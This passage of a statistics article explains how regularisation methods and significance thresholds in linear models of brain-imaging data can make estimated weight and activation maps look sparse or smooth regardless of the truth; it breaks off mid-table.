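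Kolesár and colleagues also calculated how likely a randomly chosen coding is to produce sparse coefficients. They start with a model in which one coefficient out of p is nonzero and apply a random rotation, which turns each feature into a mixture of all of them. The probability that a few coefficients still give a good approximation is on the order of p^(−p/4), which is less than 10⁻²¹ for 50 features. They acknowledge that nobody codes real variables by random rotation. Some everyday coding choices preserve sparsity. For example, if most categories of a variable have the same effect, almost any of them can serve as the baseline.

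Their own tests tended to reject sparsity in all three studies. Giannone and colleagues similarly found no sparse model in five of six economic applications. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* (2020) reports their result and examines how much such results depend on prior assumptions.

All of this evidence concerns coefficients, which are weights. Patterns depend on the coding as well, but they change in a different way. If the new features are Tx for some invertible matrix T, the pattern becomes Ta, while the weights become (Tᵀ)⁻¹w. The heartbeat example (x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d) shows how different the results can be. Replace the two sensors by their sum and their difference:

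x₁ + x₂ = s + 2d,  x₁ − x₂ = s.

| Coding | Weights | Signal pattern |
|---|---|---|
| The two sensors | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Their sum and difference | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

The recoding makes the weights sparse and the pattern dense without changing the signal, the data or the predictions. Conversely, a suitable rotation can turn any pattern into (1, 0, …, 0).

A rotation changes weights and patterns by the same rule, so the geometry behind Kolesár and colleagues' calculation applies to both. If a pattern has a single nonzero entry, a random rotation makes its entries look like independent normal draws, and the largest tenth by magnitude then account for 44% of the sum of squares.

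Some codings are more natural than others. A surgeon wants to know about places in the brain rather than rotated mixtures of places, and a biologist wants to know about genes. Their interests make it worth asking whether a pattern is sparse across places or genes, but don't make it more likely to be.

### Almost everything correlates a little

Another argument against exact zeros is empirical. Meehl (1990) argued in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* that in the social sciences, and arguably in biology, everything correlates with everything else to some extent, which he called the crud factor. Any human trait has many causes in a person's genes and life history, and those causes are correlated. For men and women to have exactly the same average on some trait, the differences in the causes and in their effects would have to cancel perfectly.

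Meehl illustrated this with two large datasets. The first contained 57,000 Minnesota high-school seniors' answers to a 1966 questionnaire about their families, plans and hobbies. Meehl and his colleague David Lykken compared 15 variables in pairs, and the relation was statistically significant in all 105 pairs. They then split two of the variables into separate yes-or-no items, which gave them 45 variables and 990 pairs, and the relation was significant in 92% of those pairs. The typical variable was significantly related to 41 of the other 44.

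The second dataset is closer to an activation pattern. About 25,000 men and 25,000 women had taken the MMPI, a personality test with 550 items. With sex as the target and the items as features, the differences between men and women are the target covariance, up to scale. These differences were significant for 507 of the 550 items, including "I like poetry" and "My hands and feet are usually warm enough".

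These results are strong evidence against exact zeros in data of this kind, but weaker evidence against maps that are nearly sparse. With 57,000 people, a correlation of 0.01 between two yes-or-no variables is significant at the usual 5% level. Meehl insisted that the correlations were often much larger, and cited typical values of 0.35 to 0.40 between the clinical scales of the MMPI. But these scales come from one questionnaire, and he noted that a shared method of measurement increases such correlations. *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks* describes psychometricians who regard even correlations between 0.10 and 0.30 as inconsequential. By that standard, a map with no zeros could still count as sparse.

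Nobody knows how large the crud factor is in most fields. *Crud (Re)Defined* (2020), a review of how psychologists use the idea, questions whether anyone can prove the crud factor exists or estimate its size. It also criticizes researchers for invoking the idea mainly to dismiss results they don't want.

A more basic limitation for activation patterns is that Meehl's correlations are entries of the target covariance c, not of the signal pattern a. Shared causes can make c dense while a remains sparse, as in the earlier example of two correlated signals. The crud factor is a good reason to expect dense covariance maps in observational data, but it doesn't determine how many features a given signal affects.

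Meehl also exempted pure experiments, in which researchers do not study the attributes people bring with them. If a researcher randomises a stimulus, its covariance with any feature it does not affect is exactly zero in the population. The number of these features depends on how far the effects of the stimulus spread.

### Structure from the process behind the data

EEG is the strongest counterexample to the claim that patterns are unstructured. Tissue and bone blur the brain's electrical currents on their way to the scalp, and the contributions of different places add up at each electrode. Haufe and colleagues write the resulting pattern as a = Lp, where p lists the currents at each place in the brain and L describes how the head transmits them. If the pattern comes from a single small current source, six numbers determine all of it, three for the source's position and three for the direction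 and strength of its current. In their recording with 59 electrodes, such a pattern could therefore take only a tiny fraction of the forms that 59 numbers allow.

Haufe and colleagues found that single sources explained the patterns of their five components very well. They also fitted single sources to the weight vectors to show what goes wrong.

| Map | Correlation with the best single source | Variance left unexplained |
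|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 0.96 to 0.98 | 4 to 8% |
| Weights | 0.27 to 0.56 | 69 to 93% |

The weights varied so sharply from one electrode to the next that the fitting procedure placed every source at the surface of the brain. Haufe and colleagues remark that it would have placed them in the skull or the skin if they had allowed it to. No physical law requires weights to look like the field of a current, since weights also have to cancel other signals.

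Five components from one person are a small sample, but *Independent EEG Sources Are Dipolar* (Delorme, Palmer and colleagues, 2012) applied 22 methods of separating signals to 13 recordings with 71 electrodes each. It measured the share of patterns for which a single source explained more than 90% of the variance. The share was 48.6% for the best method, a form of independent component analysis, and only 4.4% for principal component analysis, which forces the patterns to be perpendicular to one another. Many of the patterns from principal component analysis looked like checkerboards.

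For 18 of the methods, the share of single-source patterns rose steadily with the statistical independence of the extracted signals. This is informative because independence depends only on how the signals vary over time, so a method could achieve it without producing plausible maps. Delorme and colleagues attribute the result to the anatomy of the cortex. Nearby cells are far more densely connected than distant ones, so small patches tend to be active in synchrony, and each patch resembles a single source from a distance.

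A high score can also be an artefact of the method. Sphering, the common form of whitening discussed earlier, scored 87% because it always produces one pattern centred on each electrode, whatever the brain is doing. Even with the best method, about half of the patterns did not fit a single source. Some came from muscles or faulty electrodes, and the origin of others was uncertain.

The physics makes EEG patterns both smooth and dense. A current in one small patch of cortex reaches nearly every electrode, and an electrode's entry in the pattern is zero only if the electrode lies where the field changes sign. A signal that is sparse across locations in the brain is therefore still dense across electrodes.

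In fMRI, the blurring is more local. Neural activity changes blood flow in the surrounding tissue, so a signal from one voxel also appears in its neighbours. If the signal reaches each neighbour at half strength, a row of five voxels has the pattern (0, ½, 1, ½, 0), which is smooth but still zero at both ends. *Modeling the Sequence of Brain Volumes by Local Mesh Models* (2016) found that a voxel's nearest neighbours predicted about 57% of its variance on average. Voxels with similar activity, whether or not they were close, predicted 54%.

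Such correlations can also make a pattern look smooth when the signal is not. Suppose the signal is present only in the middle one of five voxels, where it makes up a tenth of the variance, and noise in adjacent voxels correlates at 0.5. A model that uses only the middle voxel has the output pattern (0, 0.45, 1, 0.45, 0), whereas the signal pattern is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The best linear model would avoid this error, but if a model's weights are imperfect, a smooth output pattern may reflect the noise more than the signal.

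Haufe and colleagues' fMRI example is more convincing because its patterns fit the anatomy and earlier findings on blood flow, as well as being smooth in space. They used combined fMRI and electrode recordings from the visual cortex of an anaesthetised macaque, and searched for a weighted sum of each kind of data such that the two sums correlated as strongly as possible. The voxel weights looked noisy, but the voxel pattern was smooth, and its entries stayed large along the layers of the cortex and fell off quickly across them. The electrode pattern peaked at a delay of about 5 seconds and dipped at about 15, in line with other studies of how blood flow responds to neural activity.

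Images have structure because objects cover connected areas, but those areas can be large. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which studies aerial and satellite images, gives the example of a scene almost filled by forest. An accurate explanation of the label "forest" has to mark most of the image. One such map scored 0.08 on a common measure of sparseness and a less accurate one scored 0.47, so a researcher who preferred sparse maps would have chosen the less accurate one.

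These explanations are for single images, but a linear model has only one pattern for the whole dataset. If an object always appears in the same place, its outline appears in the pattern. If a bright four-pixel object is equally likely to appear anywhere in a 64-pixel image, its presence raises the average brightness of every pixel by the same amount, 4/64 of the object's brightness. The pattern is then flat, even though the object is compact in each image.

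Linear models in general allow any activation pattern and don't make one more likely than another, but in many of the datasets people apply them to, the true patterns do have structure. Assuming sparsity or smoothness in a particular case requires a reason that is independent of the fit and applies to the features in use. For example, the physics of the head is a reason to expect patterns to be smooth across electrodes, but not to expect them to be sparse.

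## When does a penalty make the estimated map look sparse or smooth?

When features outnumber cases, as they usually do in brain imaging, researchers add a penalty to the fitting criterion. The penalty favours small weights (ridge) or few nonzero weights (lasso). Either penalty moves the output pattern away from the target covariance c, in a way that depends on the penalty and the correlations between features. Only the relative sizes of a map's entries matter here, so the examples give Σw without dividing by the output's variance.

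### Ridge makes correlated features look alike

Ridge regression minimises the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution satisfies (Σ + λI)w = c, and therefore

Σw = Σ(Σ + λI)⁻¹c = c − λw.

The effect is easiest to see along the principal directions of the features, which are perpendicular to one another and along which the features vary without correlation. If the variance along such a direction is d, ridge multiplies the part of c that lies along it by

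d/(d + λ).

Parts of c along directions with a large variance survive almost unchanged. Parts along directions with d far below λ nearly vanish.

Take two features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. They mostly rise and fall together, so the variance is 1.9 along (1, 1) and only 0.1 along (1, −1). Suppose that only the first feature is related to the target, with c = (0.4, 0). This vector is 0.2·(1, 1) + 0.2·(1, −1). For λ = 1, ridge multiplies the first part by 0.655 and the second by 0.091, which gives

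Σw = 0.131·(1, 1) + 0.018·(1, −1) = (0.149, 0.113).

A feature with no relation to the target now gets 76% of the other's importance. Other penalties give these results:

| λ | Weight of x₂ relative to x₁ | Pattern entry of x₂ relative to x₁ | Squared correlation of output and target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.90 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | −0.89 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | −0.82 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| 1 | −0.45 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
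| 10 | −0.08 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| Very large | 0 | 0.90 | 0.16 |

The distortion is hard to detect from accuracy. At λ = 0.1, the model predicts almost as well as the best one, but x₂ already has nearly a third of the importance of x₁ in its pattern.

As the penalty grows, the weights become a better map of c. Under a very strong penalty, w is approximately c/λ, so the weights are nearly proportional to the target covariance, and multiplying them by Σ only blurs the map. In this example, the weights map c better than Σw does once λ exceeds about 0.44. This may partly explain why, in the 64-sensor simulation by Haufe and colleagues, the weights with an L2 penalty resembled the planted pattern more than the unpenalised weights did.

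If correlated features are also neighbours, the blurring produces a smooth map. For example, five voxels in a row might each correlate at 0.7 with the next, at 0.49 with the one after that, and so on, while only the middle voxel covaries with the target. A very strong ridge penalty then turns the single peak into a pattern proportional to (0.49, 0.7, 1, 0.7, 0.49), which looks like a gradual spread of activity around a centre.

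Smoothing the brain images before the fit has a similar effect on the weights. *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* (Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) shows that when ridge regression predicts many targets at once, every prediction is a weighted sum of the training targets. By similar algebra, the weight vector is a weighted sum of the training images. A weighted sum of smoothed images is equally smoothed, so the estimated map is too, whatever the true map looks like.

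### What ridge assumes about the pattern

In the two-feature example, the penalty mostly suppresses the part of c that a sample determines best, although a penalty is meant to suppress noise. With 100 cases and a target of variance 1, the sampling error of ĉ is about 0.14 along (1, 1) and about 0.04 along (1, −1). The true c has a component of length 0.28 along each direction. Ridge shrinks the (1, −1) component by 91%, even though that component is nearly seven times as large as its sampling error.

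This would make sense only if large values along (1, −1) were unlikely before seeing the data. Carroll, Cecchi and colleagues (2008) note in *Prediction and interpretation of distributed neural activity with sparse models* that an L2 penalty amounts to assuming that the weights come from a normal distribution. If the weights are independent normal draws with variance τ², and the best linear model leaves an error variance of σ², the best penalty for prediction with N cases is λ = σ²/(Nτ²). For given features, the same penalty gives the smallest expected squared error for the pattern, because the pattern is a linear function of the weights.

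But if the weights have no preferred direction, the target covariance c = Σw has one. With a correlation of 0.9, its part along (1, 1) is typically 19 times as large as its part along (1, −1), because the variances in those directions are 1.9 and 0.1. Using ridge therefore means assuming that correlated features have similar pattern entries. If the entries of c had no preferred direction instead, the best estimate would shrink the directions with *large* variance more, because their sampling error is larger. Haufe and colleagues warn that penalising the weights imposes an assumption on the signals that is hard to assess and can change with the covariance of the data. Ridge's assumption is strong, but it can at least be written down.

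### When more data remove the bias

The bias disappears if λ becomes small compared with the variance of every direction that contains part of c. Whether this happens as the sample grows depends partly on whether the program sums or averages the squared errors. Otsuka and colleagues add the penalty to the sum, as many programs do. A penalty of 100 then corresponds to λ = 100/N, which is 1 with 100 cases and 0.01 with 10,000. In the example, this increase in sample size reduces the spurious entry of x₂ from 76% to 4% of the entry of x₁ with the same penalty. If a program averages the squared errors instead, a fixed penalty leaves the same bias at any sample size.

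Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts held-out cases. If the number of features is fixed, the chosen λ tends to fall roughly as 1/N, in line with the formula above, and the bias goes away. It goes away last along the directions with the smallest variance, which distinguish between highly correlated features. For example, when λ has dropped to 0.001, a direction with d = 0.001 still loses half of its part of c.

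### Early stopping and principal components

Some methods have no explicit penalty but change the map in much the same way. Many models are trained by gradient descent, which starts with weights of zero and repeatedly adds a small multiple η of c − Σw. After t steps the pattern contains the fraction

1 − (1 − ηd)ᵗ

of the part of c along a direction with variance d. The training learns directions with a large variance first, so stopping early leaves out most of what distinguishes correlated features. The total amount of training, ηt, plays roughly the role of 1/λ.

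Another common approach is to keep only the principal directions with the largest variance and fit least squares to those. The fraction is then 1 for the directions one keeps and 0 for the rest. For the two correlated features with c = (0.4, 0), the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Fraction kept along (1, 1) | Fraction kept along (1, −1) | Σw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1 | 1 | (0.4, 0) |
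| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0.66 | 0.09 | (0.149, 0.113) |
| Early stopping, ηt = 1 in many small steps | 0.85 | 0.10 | (0.189, 0.151) |
| First principal component only | 1 | 0 | (0.2, 0.2) |

Longer training removes the bias of early stopping, but more cases don't remove the bias of keeping a fixed number of components. With one component, the two features come out exactly equal in a sample of any size. The bias is small when the signal lies mostly within the components kept. Before one of their analyses without labels, Haufe and colleagues reduced their 64 simulated sensors to ten principal components, and the resulting patterns still closely resembled the planted one. Those patterns could only be combinations of the ten components, so the planted pattern must have lain mostly within them.

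### Lasso on the weights

The lasso replaces the squares in the penalty with absolute values. Write the criterion as half the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of |wⱼ|. At the solution, c and the output pattern are related feature by feature:

- if wⱼ is not zero, (Σw)ⱼ is cⱼ moved by exactly λ against the sign of wⱼ;
- if wⱼ is zero, (Σw)ⱼ and cⱼ differ by at most λ.

The lasso can set thousands of weights to zero, but the resulting model's pattern differs from the target covariance by at most λ at every feature.

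Let the two features correlate at 0.9 again, with c = (0.5, 0.45) and λ = 0.1. The weights are (0.4, 0), and

Σw = (0.4, 0.36).

The differences from c are 0.1 and 0.09, as the conditions require. The second feature has zero weight, but its value in the pattern is 90% of the first feature's, the same ratio as in c. Its weight would be zero even without the penalty, when the weights would be (0.5, 0), because the second feature adds nothing to the prediction once the first is included.

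With real samples, the lasso also drops features that do help predict the target. Suppose two features correlate at 0.99 and both have a covariance of 0.5 with the target, so the best unpenalised weights are equal. For λ = 0.1, the lasso drops one of them when their sample covariances with the target differ by more than about 0.004. With 200 cases, the sampling error of that difference is about 0.01, so in roughly two-thirds of samples one feature gets all the weight, and which one is random. The pattern is about (0.4, 0.396) if the first feature is kept and (0.396, 0.4) if the second is.

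The number of cases also limits how dense a lasso map can be. Carroll and colleagues cite a result that a lasso fit must have fewer nonzero weights than cases. Their recordings had 704 time points and at least 33,000 voxels, so a lasso map gives zero weight to about 98% of the voxels even if every voxel responds to the task.

There are still good reasons to use the lasso. Otsuka and colleagues summarise the theory that if only s of M features have nonzero weights in the true mapping, the lasso can predict accurately with on the order of s·log M cases. For 10 relevant features out of 10,000, that expression is about 92, whereas ordinary least squares would need more than 10,000 cases. They also give a reason to expect sparsity that is independent of the fit. Cells in the visual cortex respond selectively, so when researchers predict similarly selective image features from brain activity, each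 image feature should depend on only a few voxels. Both arguments concern the weights, and neither implies that only a few voxels covary with the image feature.

### Penalising differences between neighbours

Other penalties depend on how the features are arranged. One adds λ times the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring weights. For three uncorrelated features in a row with variance 1, c = (0, 0.3, 0) and λ = 1, the fitted weights are (0.075, 0.15, 0.075). The pattern is the same as the weight vector here because the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The penalty therefore gives each neighbour half the weight of the only relevant feature, in both the weight vector and the pattern. The total-variation penalty that Michel and colleagues introduced for brain images uses absolute differences instead of squared ones, so it favours flat patches with sharp edges.

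When features are correlated, smooth weights do not always produce a smooth pattern. A very strong penalty on differences makes all three weights equal. If the first two features correlate at 0.9 and the third is unrelated to both, equal weights give the pattern (1.9, 1.9, 1). The step between the second and third entries comes entirely from the correlation between the first two features.

### Lasso on the pattern

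The sparse patterns in the simulation by Haufe and colleagues came from a lasso regression of the features on the model's output, which penalises the pattern rather than the weights. With only one signal, the regression separates into one problem per feature. Each is solved by soft thresholding, which moves the feature's covariance with the output towards zero by a fixed amount and sets it to zero if its magnitude is smaller than that amount.

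With a threshold of 0.10 and an output of variance 1, the dense pattern

(0.30, 0.20, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05)

becomes

(0.20, 0.10, 0.02, 0, 0).

The penalty sets two entries to zero and also changes the relative sizes of the rest. The first entry was 2.5 times as large as the third and is now 10 times as large. The top two features made up 67% of the total and now make up 94%. The procedure never compares features with one another, so it can't detect that a signal is confined to a few places. It returns a sparse map whenever some entries are smaller than the threshold.

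Whether thresholding makes the estimate more accurate depends on how many true entries are zero. If the threshold equals the standard error of an entry, soft thresholding reduces the expected squared error at a truly zero entry by 85%. At an entry far above the threshold, soft thresholding doubles the expected squared error because it adds a bias as large as the standard error. If all nonzero entries are that large, thresholding lowers the total expected squared error only when more than about 54% of the entries are zero. With a threshold of two standard errors, more than about 80% must be zero.

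Haufe and colleagues also suggest putting the penalty on Σw while fitting the backward model, so that the assumption applies to the pattern from the start. This brings the correlations between features back in. Take the two features that correlate at 0.9, a penalty of 0.2, and two possible truths:

| | Only x₁ covaries with the target | Both features covary with it |
|---|---|---|
| Target covariance c | (0.4, 0) | (0.4, 0.36) |
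| Lasso on the weights: weights | (0.2, 0) | (0.2, 0) |
| Lasso on the weights: output pattern | (0.2, 0.18) | (0.2, 0.18) |
| Soft thresholding of c | (0.2, 0) | (0.2, 0.16) |
| Penalty on Σw during the fit: output pattern | (0.36, 0) | (0.04, 0) |

When the true pattern is sparse, the penalty on Σw works very well, because it gives the suppressor a nonzero weight but sets its entry in the pattern to exactly zero. When both features carry the signal, the same penalty sets one of their pattern entries to zero and shrinks the other nearly to zero. Soft thresholding is safer in this case because it keeps both.

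### Can a penalty make the weights interpretable?

The two columns of that table have the same entries for the lasso on the weights because the fitted model is identical for both datasets, even though x₂ is related to the target in only one of them. Only the weights give the correct map in the first dataset, and only the output pattern does in the second. No transformation of the fitted model can distinguish the two cases, because the penalty has removed the information needed to do so.

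Haufe and colleagues argue that penalising a backward model does not make its weights interpretable, because sparse weights do not necessarily give a sparse pattern. They still recommend penalties when data are scarce, because a penalty can improve the estimate of the signal. On their account, the quality of the pattern depends on that estimate, not on whether the weights look plausible.

Kia (2016), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Brain Decoding*, replies that this conclusion rests on the assumption that people choose the penalty by accuracy. With a better criterion, a suitable penalty could improve the weight map too. Kia defines the interpretability of a weight map as the cosine of its angle to the true map, averaged over repeated samples, so that 1 means a perfect match in direction. Interpretability is the product of how closely the maps from different samples agree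 with their average and how closely that average agrees with the true map.

Kia's toy experiment uses the two-class data of Haufe and colleagues, in which only x₁ differs between the classes but the best weights are proportional to (1, 2). A lasso with increasing penalties gave these results:

| Penalty | Accuracy | Direction of the weights | Cosine with the true map (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.8% | (0.45, 0.89) | 0.44 |
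| 10 | 98.8% | (0.46, 0.87) | 0.45 |
| 100 | 98.4% | (0.58, 0.81) | 0.58 |
| 500 | 92.9% | (1, 0) | 1 |

Accuracy is highest at a penalty of 10, but the weights there are still badly misleading. A different penalty gives exactly the right map, with accuracy six percentage points lower.

This refutes the claim that penalties can never make weights interpretable, but it is weak support for using them that way. The lasso succeeds because the true pattern is sparse and the one feature it keeps happens to be the right one, as in the first column of the earlier table. The loss of accuracy is also unnecessary, since the unpenalised model classifies 98.8% of cases correctly and its output pattern already points along (1, 0).

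Kia objects that the transformation needs a feature covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from few samples. *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding* (Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues, 2017) repeats the objection. This difficulty affects the weights, but not the output pattern of a least-squares model, which is proportional to the sample covariance between the features and the target.

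Outside a toy example, nobody knows the true map, so Kia needed a substitute for it. The data were recordings of the magnetic field outside the head (magnetoencephalography, or MEG) from 16 people who looked at faces and scrambled faces. There were 306 sensors and 250 time points, hence 76,500 features. As the reference map Kia used the difference between the average responses to the two kinds of image, then chose the lasso penalty for each person in two ways:

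| Average over 16 people | Penalty chosen by accuracy | Penalty chosen by accuracy and similarity to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Similarity to the reference map | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Agreement between resampled datasets | 0.68 | 0.83 |

The gain in similarity was bound to appear, because the model with the highest sum of accuracy and similarity must be at least as similar to the reference as the model with the highest accuracy. The experiment does show that people can double the similarity by giving up four percentage points of accuracy.

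A larger problem is that anyone who can compute the reference, the difference between the class averages, to choose a penalty could simply display it instead. Kia's appendix shows that this difference is the output pattern of a least-squares classifier. Kia argues that the classifier is more sensitive, since a standard feature-by-feature test found no significant difference in any of the 16 people, although the classifiers were right about 80% of the time. That is a good reason to use a classifier to detect whether the brain responds differently to faces, but it doesn't make the classifier's weights a better map of where and when.

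### Equally accurate models with different maps

Accuracy is a poor guide to weights. An error of size δ in the weights along a principal direction with variance d adds dδ² to the mean squared prediction error. If d = 0.001, a large weight error of 1 adds only 0.001, which no ordinary test set can detect. Models that predict equally well can therefore have very different weights, even though their patterns are similar.

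Carroll and colleagues found such models in fMRI data from three people playing a virtual-reality game. Each person had 24 records of events and experiences during the game, such as hearing instructions or picking up an object. They predicted each record with the elastic net, training each model on one run of the game and testing it on another. The elastic net combines an L1 penalty with an L2 penalty. The L2 part makes the model more likely to include several correlated voxels instead of a single representative.

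Raising the L2 penalty from 0.1 to 2.0 hardly changed accuracy but changed the maps considerably. They usually included more voxels, in tighter clusters, and more of those voxels reappeared when Carroll and colleagues trained on the other run. For models predicting when instructions were playing, the stronger penalty gave 25 large clusters, mainly in language areas. The weaker penalty gave a more scattered map, and three of its main clusters had no counterpart among the stronger penalty's clusters. One of the three was in the precuneus, a region associated with working memory, so a reader who saw only one of the maps could have reached a different conclusion about whether working memory was involved.

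Carroll and colleagues interpret the clusters as evidence for localised activity within a distributed response, but a penalty that brings in correlated voxels would produce clusters even without localised activity, because nearby voxels are correlated. The better agreement between runs is also less informative than it looks. Carroll and colleagues point out that, as the L2 penalty grows without limit, the elastic net becomes soft thresholding of each voxel's correlation with the target. A stronger L2 penalty therefore moves the weights towards a feature-by-feature map, which is more stable than ordinary weights whether or not the true response is clustered.

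Carroll and colleagues also fitted models to voxels picked at random. With several hundred voxels, these models predicted about as well as models whose voxels had been selected for their relation to the target. They take this as strong evidence that information is distributed through the brain. The result also means that a sparse map with good accuracy may be one of very many such maps.

In *Finding Distributed Needles in Neural Haystacks* (2021), Cox and Rogers tested standard methods on simulated brains in which they knew which units carried information. They trained a small neural network ten times to reproduce 72 patterns from two categories, and treated each trained network, with noise added, as one person's brain. Some informative units were individually a little more active for one category. Others represented the category only jointly, and each unit's response varied between networks.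 The remaining units carried no information about the category.

| Method | Accuracy on new items | Units in the map |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 59.2% | All units had nonzero weights; large weights were no more common on informative units than chance would predict |
| Lasso | 57.2% | Three informative units and no others |
| Sparse-overlapping-sets lasso | 68.3% | Most informative units |

Ridge and lasso did not differ significantly in accuracy. The ridge map suggests that the information is everywhere and the lasso map that it is in three units, and both are wrong. The lasso's three units were all correct, so its nonzero weights were trustworthy here, but its zeros were almost no evidence that a unit was uninformative. Comparing average activity one unit at a time left the opposite gap. It found the individually informative units but missed the others, because their responses cancelled out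 across networks.

Cox and Rogers helped to develop the last method in the table. It fits all the brains together and penalizes nonzero weights less when they lie close to one another and in similar places in different brains, without requiring the weights to be equal. In the simulation, the informative units did lie in groups, so the penalty matched the truth, and both the map and the accuracy improved.

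Cox and Rogers then applied the methods to fMRI recordings of ten people who had viewed pictures of celebrities, places and objects. In telling faces from everything else, the lasso was right 88.6% of the time and their own method 86.8%, a difference that was not significant. The lasso map showed a few areas towards the back and underside of the brain, in line with the textbook view of face perception, while the map from their own method extended over all four lobes.

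The true pattern is unknown here, but Cox and Rogers found a way to test the lasso's zeros. They fitted the lasso again using only voxels in the frontal and parietal lobes, which the first lasso map had left blank. The refitted model still recognised faces 82% of the time. The first map was therefore blank there because other voxels made these redundant, not because they lacked information. Cox and Rogers also checked that their own method doesn't spread every map across the brain. For places, it returned a compact region. However, any single voxel on their face map could still be a suppressor, because accurate decoding from the frontal and parietal lobes shows only that those voxels together contain information about faces.

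## How can a sparse truth be told from a sparse-looking estimate?

A map can have large blank areas even if nobody used a penalty, because researchers often display only the features that pass a significance test. Suppose that 100 features all correlate with the target at exactly 0.10, so the true map is flat, and that a researcher displays the features with p below 0.001. The result depends on the number of cases:

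| Cases | Features that pass, on average | Smallest correlation that passes | Average correlation among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 500 | 15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 2,000 | 88 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

With 100 cases, the map omits 99 features that are just as closely related to the target as the one it shows, and it makes that one look three and a half times as strong as it is. Both errors come from the threshold. A feature with a true correlation of 0.10 can reach 0.32 only if its sampling error is large and positive, so most such features fall short and any that pass look too strong. A map made from another 100 cases would probably show a different feature.

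The omitted features can matter a great deal. If the 100 features were uncorrelated with one another, together they would account for all of the target's variance, since 100 × 0.10² = 1. Four uncorrelated features that each had a correlation of 0.50 with the target would too, since 4 × 0.50² = 1. With 100 cases, each of those four would pass the threshold about 98% of the time. The dense truth and the sparse one therefore both produce a map with a few features on an empty background.

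### What small brain-imaging studies miss

Cremers, Wager and Yarkoni (2017) simulated brains with these two kinds of truth in *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI*. Each simulation had 10,000 people and a slice of 4,713 voxels, whose activity could correlate with a trait such as extraversion. In the "weak diffuse" version, about 72% of the voxels had correlations between 0.05 and 0.14 in absolute value. In the "strong localised" version, 3.8% had correlations between 0.61 and 0.80. Cremers and colleagues then drew 2,000 random samples of 10 to 150 people and kept the voxels with p below 0.01.

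A sample of 20 people was enough to detect 85% of the true voxels when the effects were localised, but even 150 people revealed fewer than 9% when the effects were diffuse. Every sample from either version still had at least one detected true voxel, so a small study of diffuse effects would always have had a result to publish. With 30 people, the diffuse effects produced maps with a few isolated spots and large correlations, which looked more like the localised version than the diffuse truth.

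Such a map is barely distinguishable from one of pure noise. At this threshold and with 30 people, a voxel with a true correlation of 0.10 passes about 2% of the time, compared with 1% for a voxel with no correlation.

Cremers and colleagues next asked which version real data resemble. They used scans of 485 people from the Human Connectome Project, who had watched short films of shapes that either seemed to interact like living things or moved at random. They correlated the difference in each voxel's response to the two kinds of film with the trait of agreeableness, and the strongest correlation in the full sample was 0.25. They then drew eight samples of 30 people and used a threshold of p below 0.001. The same voxels almost never passed in different samples. With 30 people, a correlation must exceed about 0.57 to pass this threshold, so every voxel that passed had a correlation more than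 twice as large as the strongest one in the full sample.

Cremers and colleagues call this tendency of small studies the "localizationist bias". It also affects their full sample of 485 people, where a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to pass the same threshold. That would exclude every effect in the weak diffuse simulation. They acknowledge that their full-sample map probably still looks too localised.

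The problem is less serious for differences between conditions within the same people. Samples of 15 people were enough to find many of the main regions that responded differently to the two kinds of film. Correlations with traits are harder to detect because they depend on differences between people. Ooi and colleagues note that reliable studies of these correlations typically need thousands of participants.

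### What appears after massive averaging

Researchers can also reduce noise by repeating a task many times. Javier Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues (2012) scanned only three people, but each performed the same task 500 times. The magazine *Discover* reports that a few dozen repetitions are more usual. Going from 25 repetitions to 500 reduces the noise in the average response by a factor of about 4.5. According to *BOLD Connectivity Dynamics*, a project page of the US National Institute of Mental Health, the task combined simple visual stimulation with a task to control attention. Signal changes that followed its timing appeared in over 95% of the brain. *Discover* describes a similar result from Benjamin Thyreau and colleagues, who had data from 1,326 people.

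Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues attribute the sparseness of ordinary fMRI maps to noise and to overly strict models of the response. More data can't correct an overly strict model. Suppose an area responds briefly when a stimulus appears and again when it disappears. Its activity covaries little with a predicted response that stays high throughout, so the area can be missing from the map no matter how many times the stimulus is repeated.

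*Whole-brain, gray and white matter time-locked functional signal changes with simple tasks* looks for any signal that repeats at the frequency of the task, once a minute, which avoids assuming a response shape. For every task, nearly all regions showed such a signal, including white matter, which consists mainly of the connections between brain areas. In the four regions compared across conditions, the signal was absent at rest.

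These results show that responses to a task are widespread, but not that every responding area helps perform it. Breathing or heart rate could change with the task and alter blood oxygen throughout the brain, and this effect would also be absent at rest. But a single body-wide change is unlikely to explain everything, because Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues found that the shape of the response varied between regions in a pattern that was symmetrical across the two halves of the brain and similar in all three people.

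The maps were dense but uneven. In the later study, visual tasks still produced their strongest signals in the visual cortex, and movement tasks in the areas that control movement. An ordinary thresholded map can therefore correctly show where the response is strongest but miss weaker responses elsewhere.

### Estimating the degree of sparsity

A lasso assumes that many weights are zero and a ridge regression assumes that none are, so neither can be used to estimate how many are zero. *Economic Predictions with Big Data* (Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri, 2021) estimates this number from the data. In its model, each weight is zero with probability 1 − q. With probability q, it comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²γ², where σ² is the variance of the prediction error. A small q makes the model sparse, and a small γ shrinks the nonzero weights towards zero. The prior makes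 every q between 0 and 1 equally likely.

Both parameters are important because a model without shrinkage can avoid overfitting only by dropping features, so it would come out sparse almost regardless of the truth. In the fitted models, a larger q usually went with a smaller γ, so models with many predictors worked well because they kept the weights small.

Giannone and colleagues applied the method to six well-known economic datasets:

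| What the model predicts | Possible predictors | Most likely share of nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|
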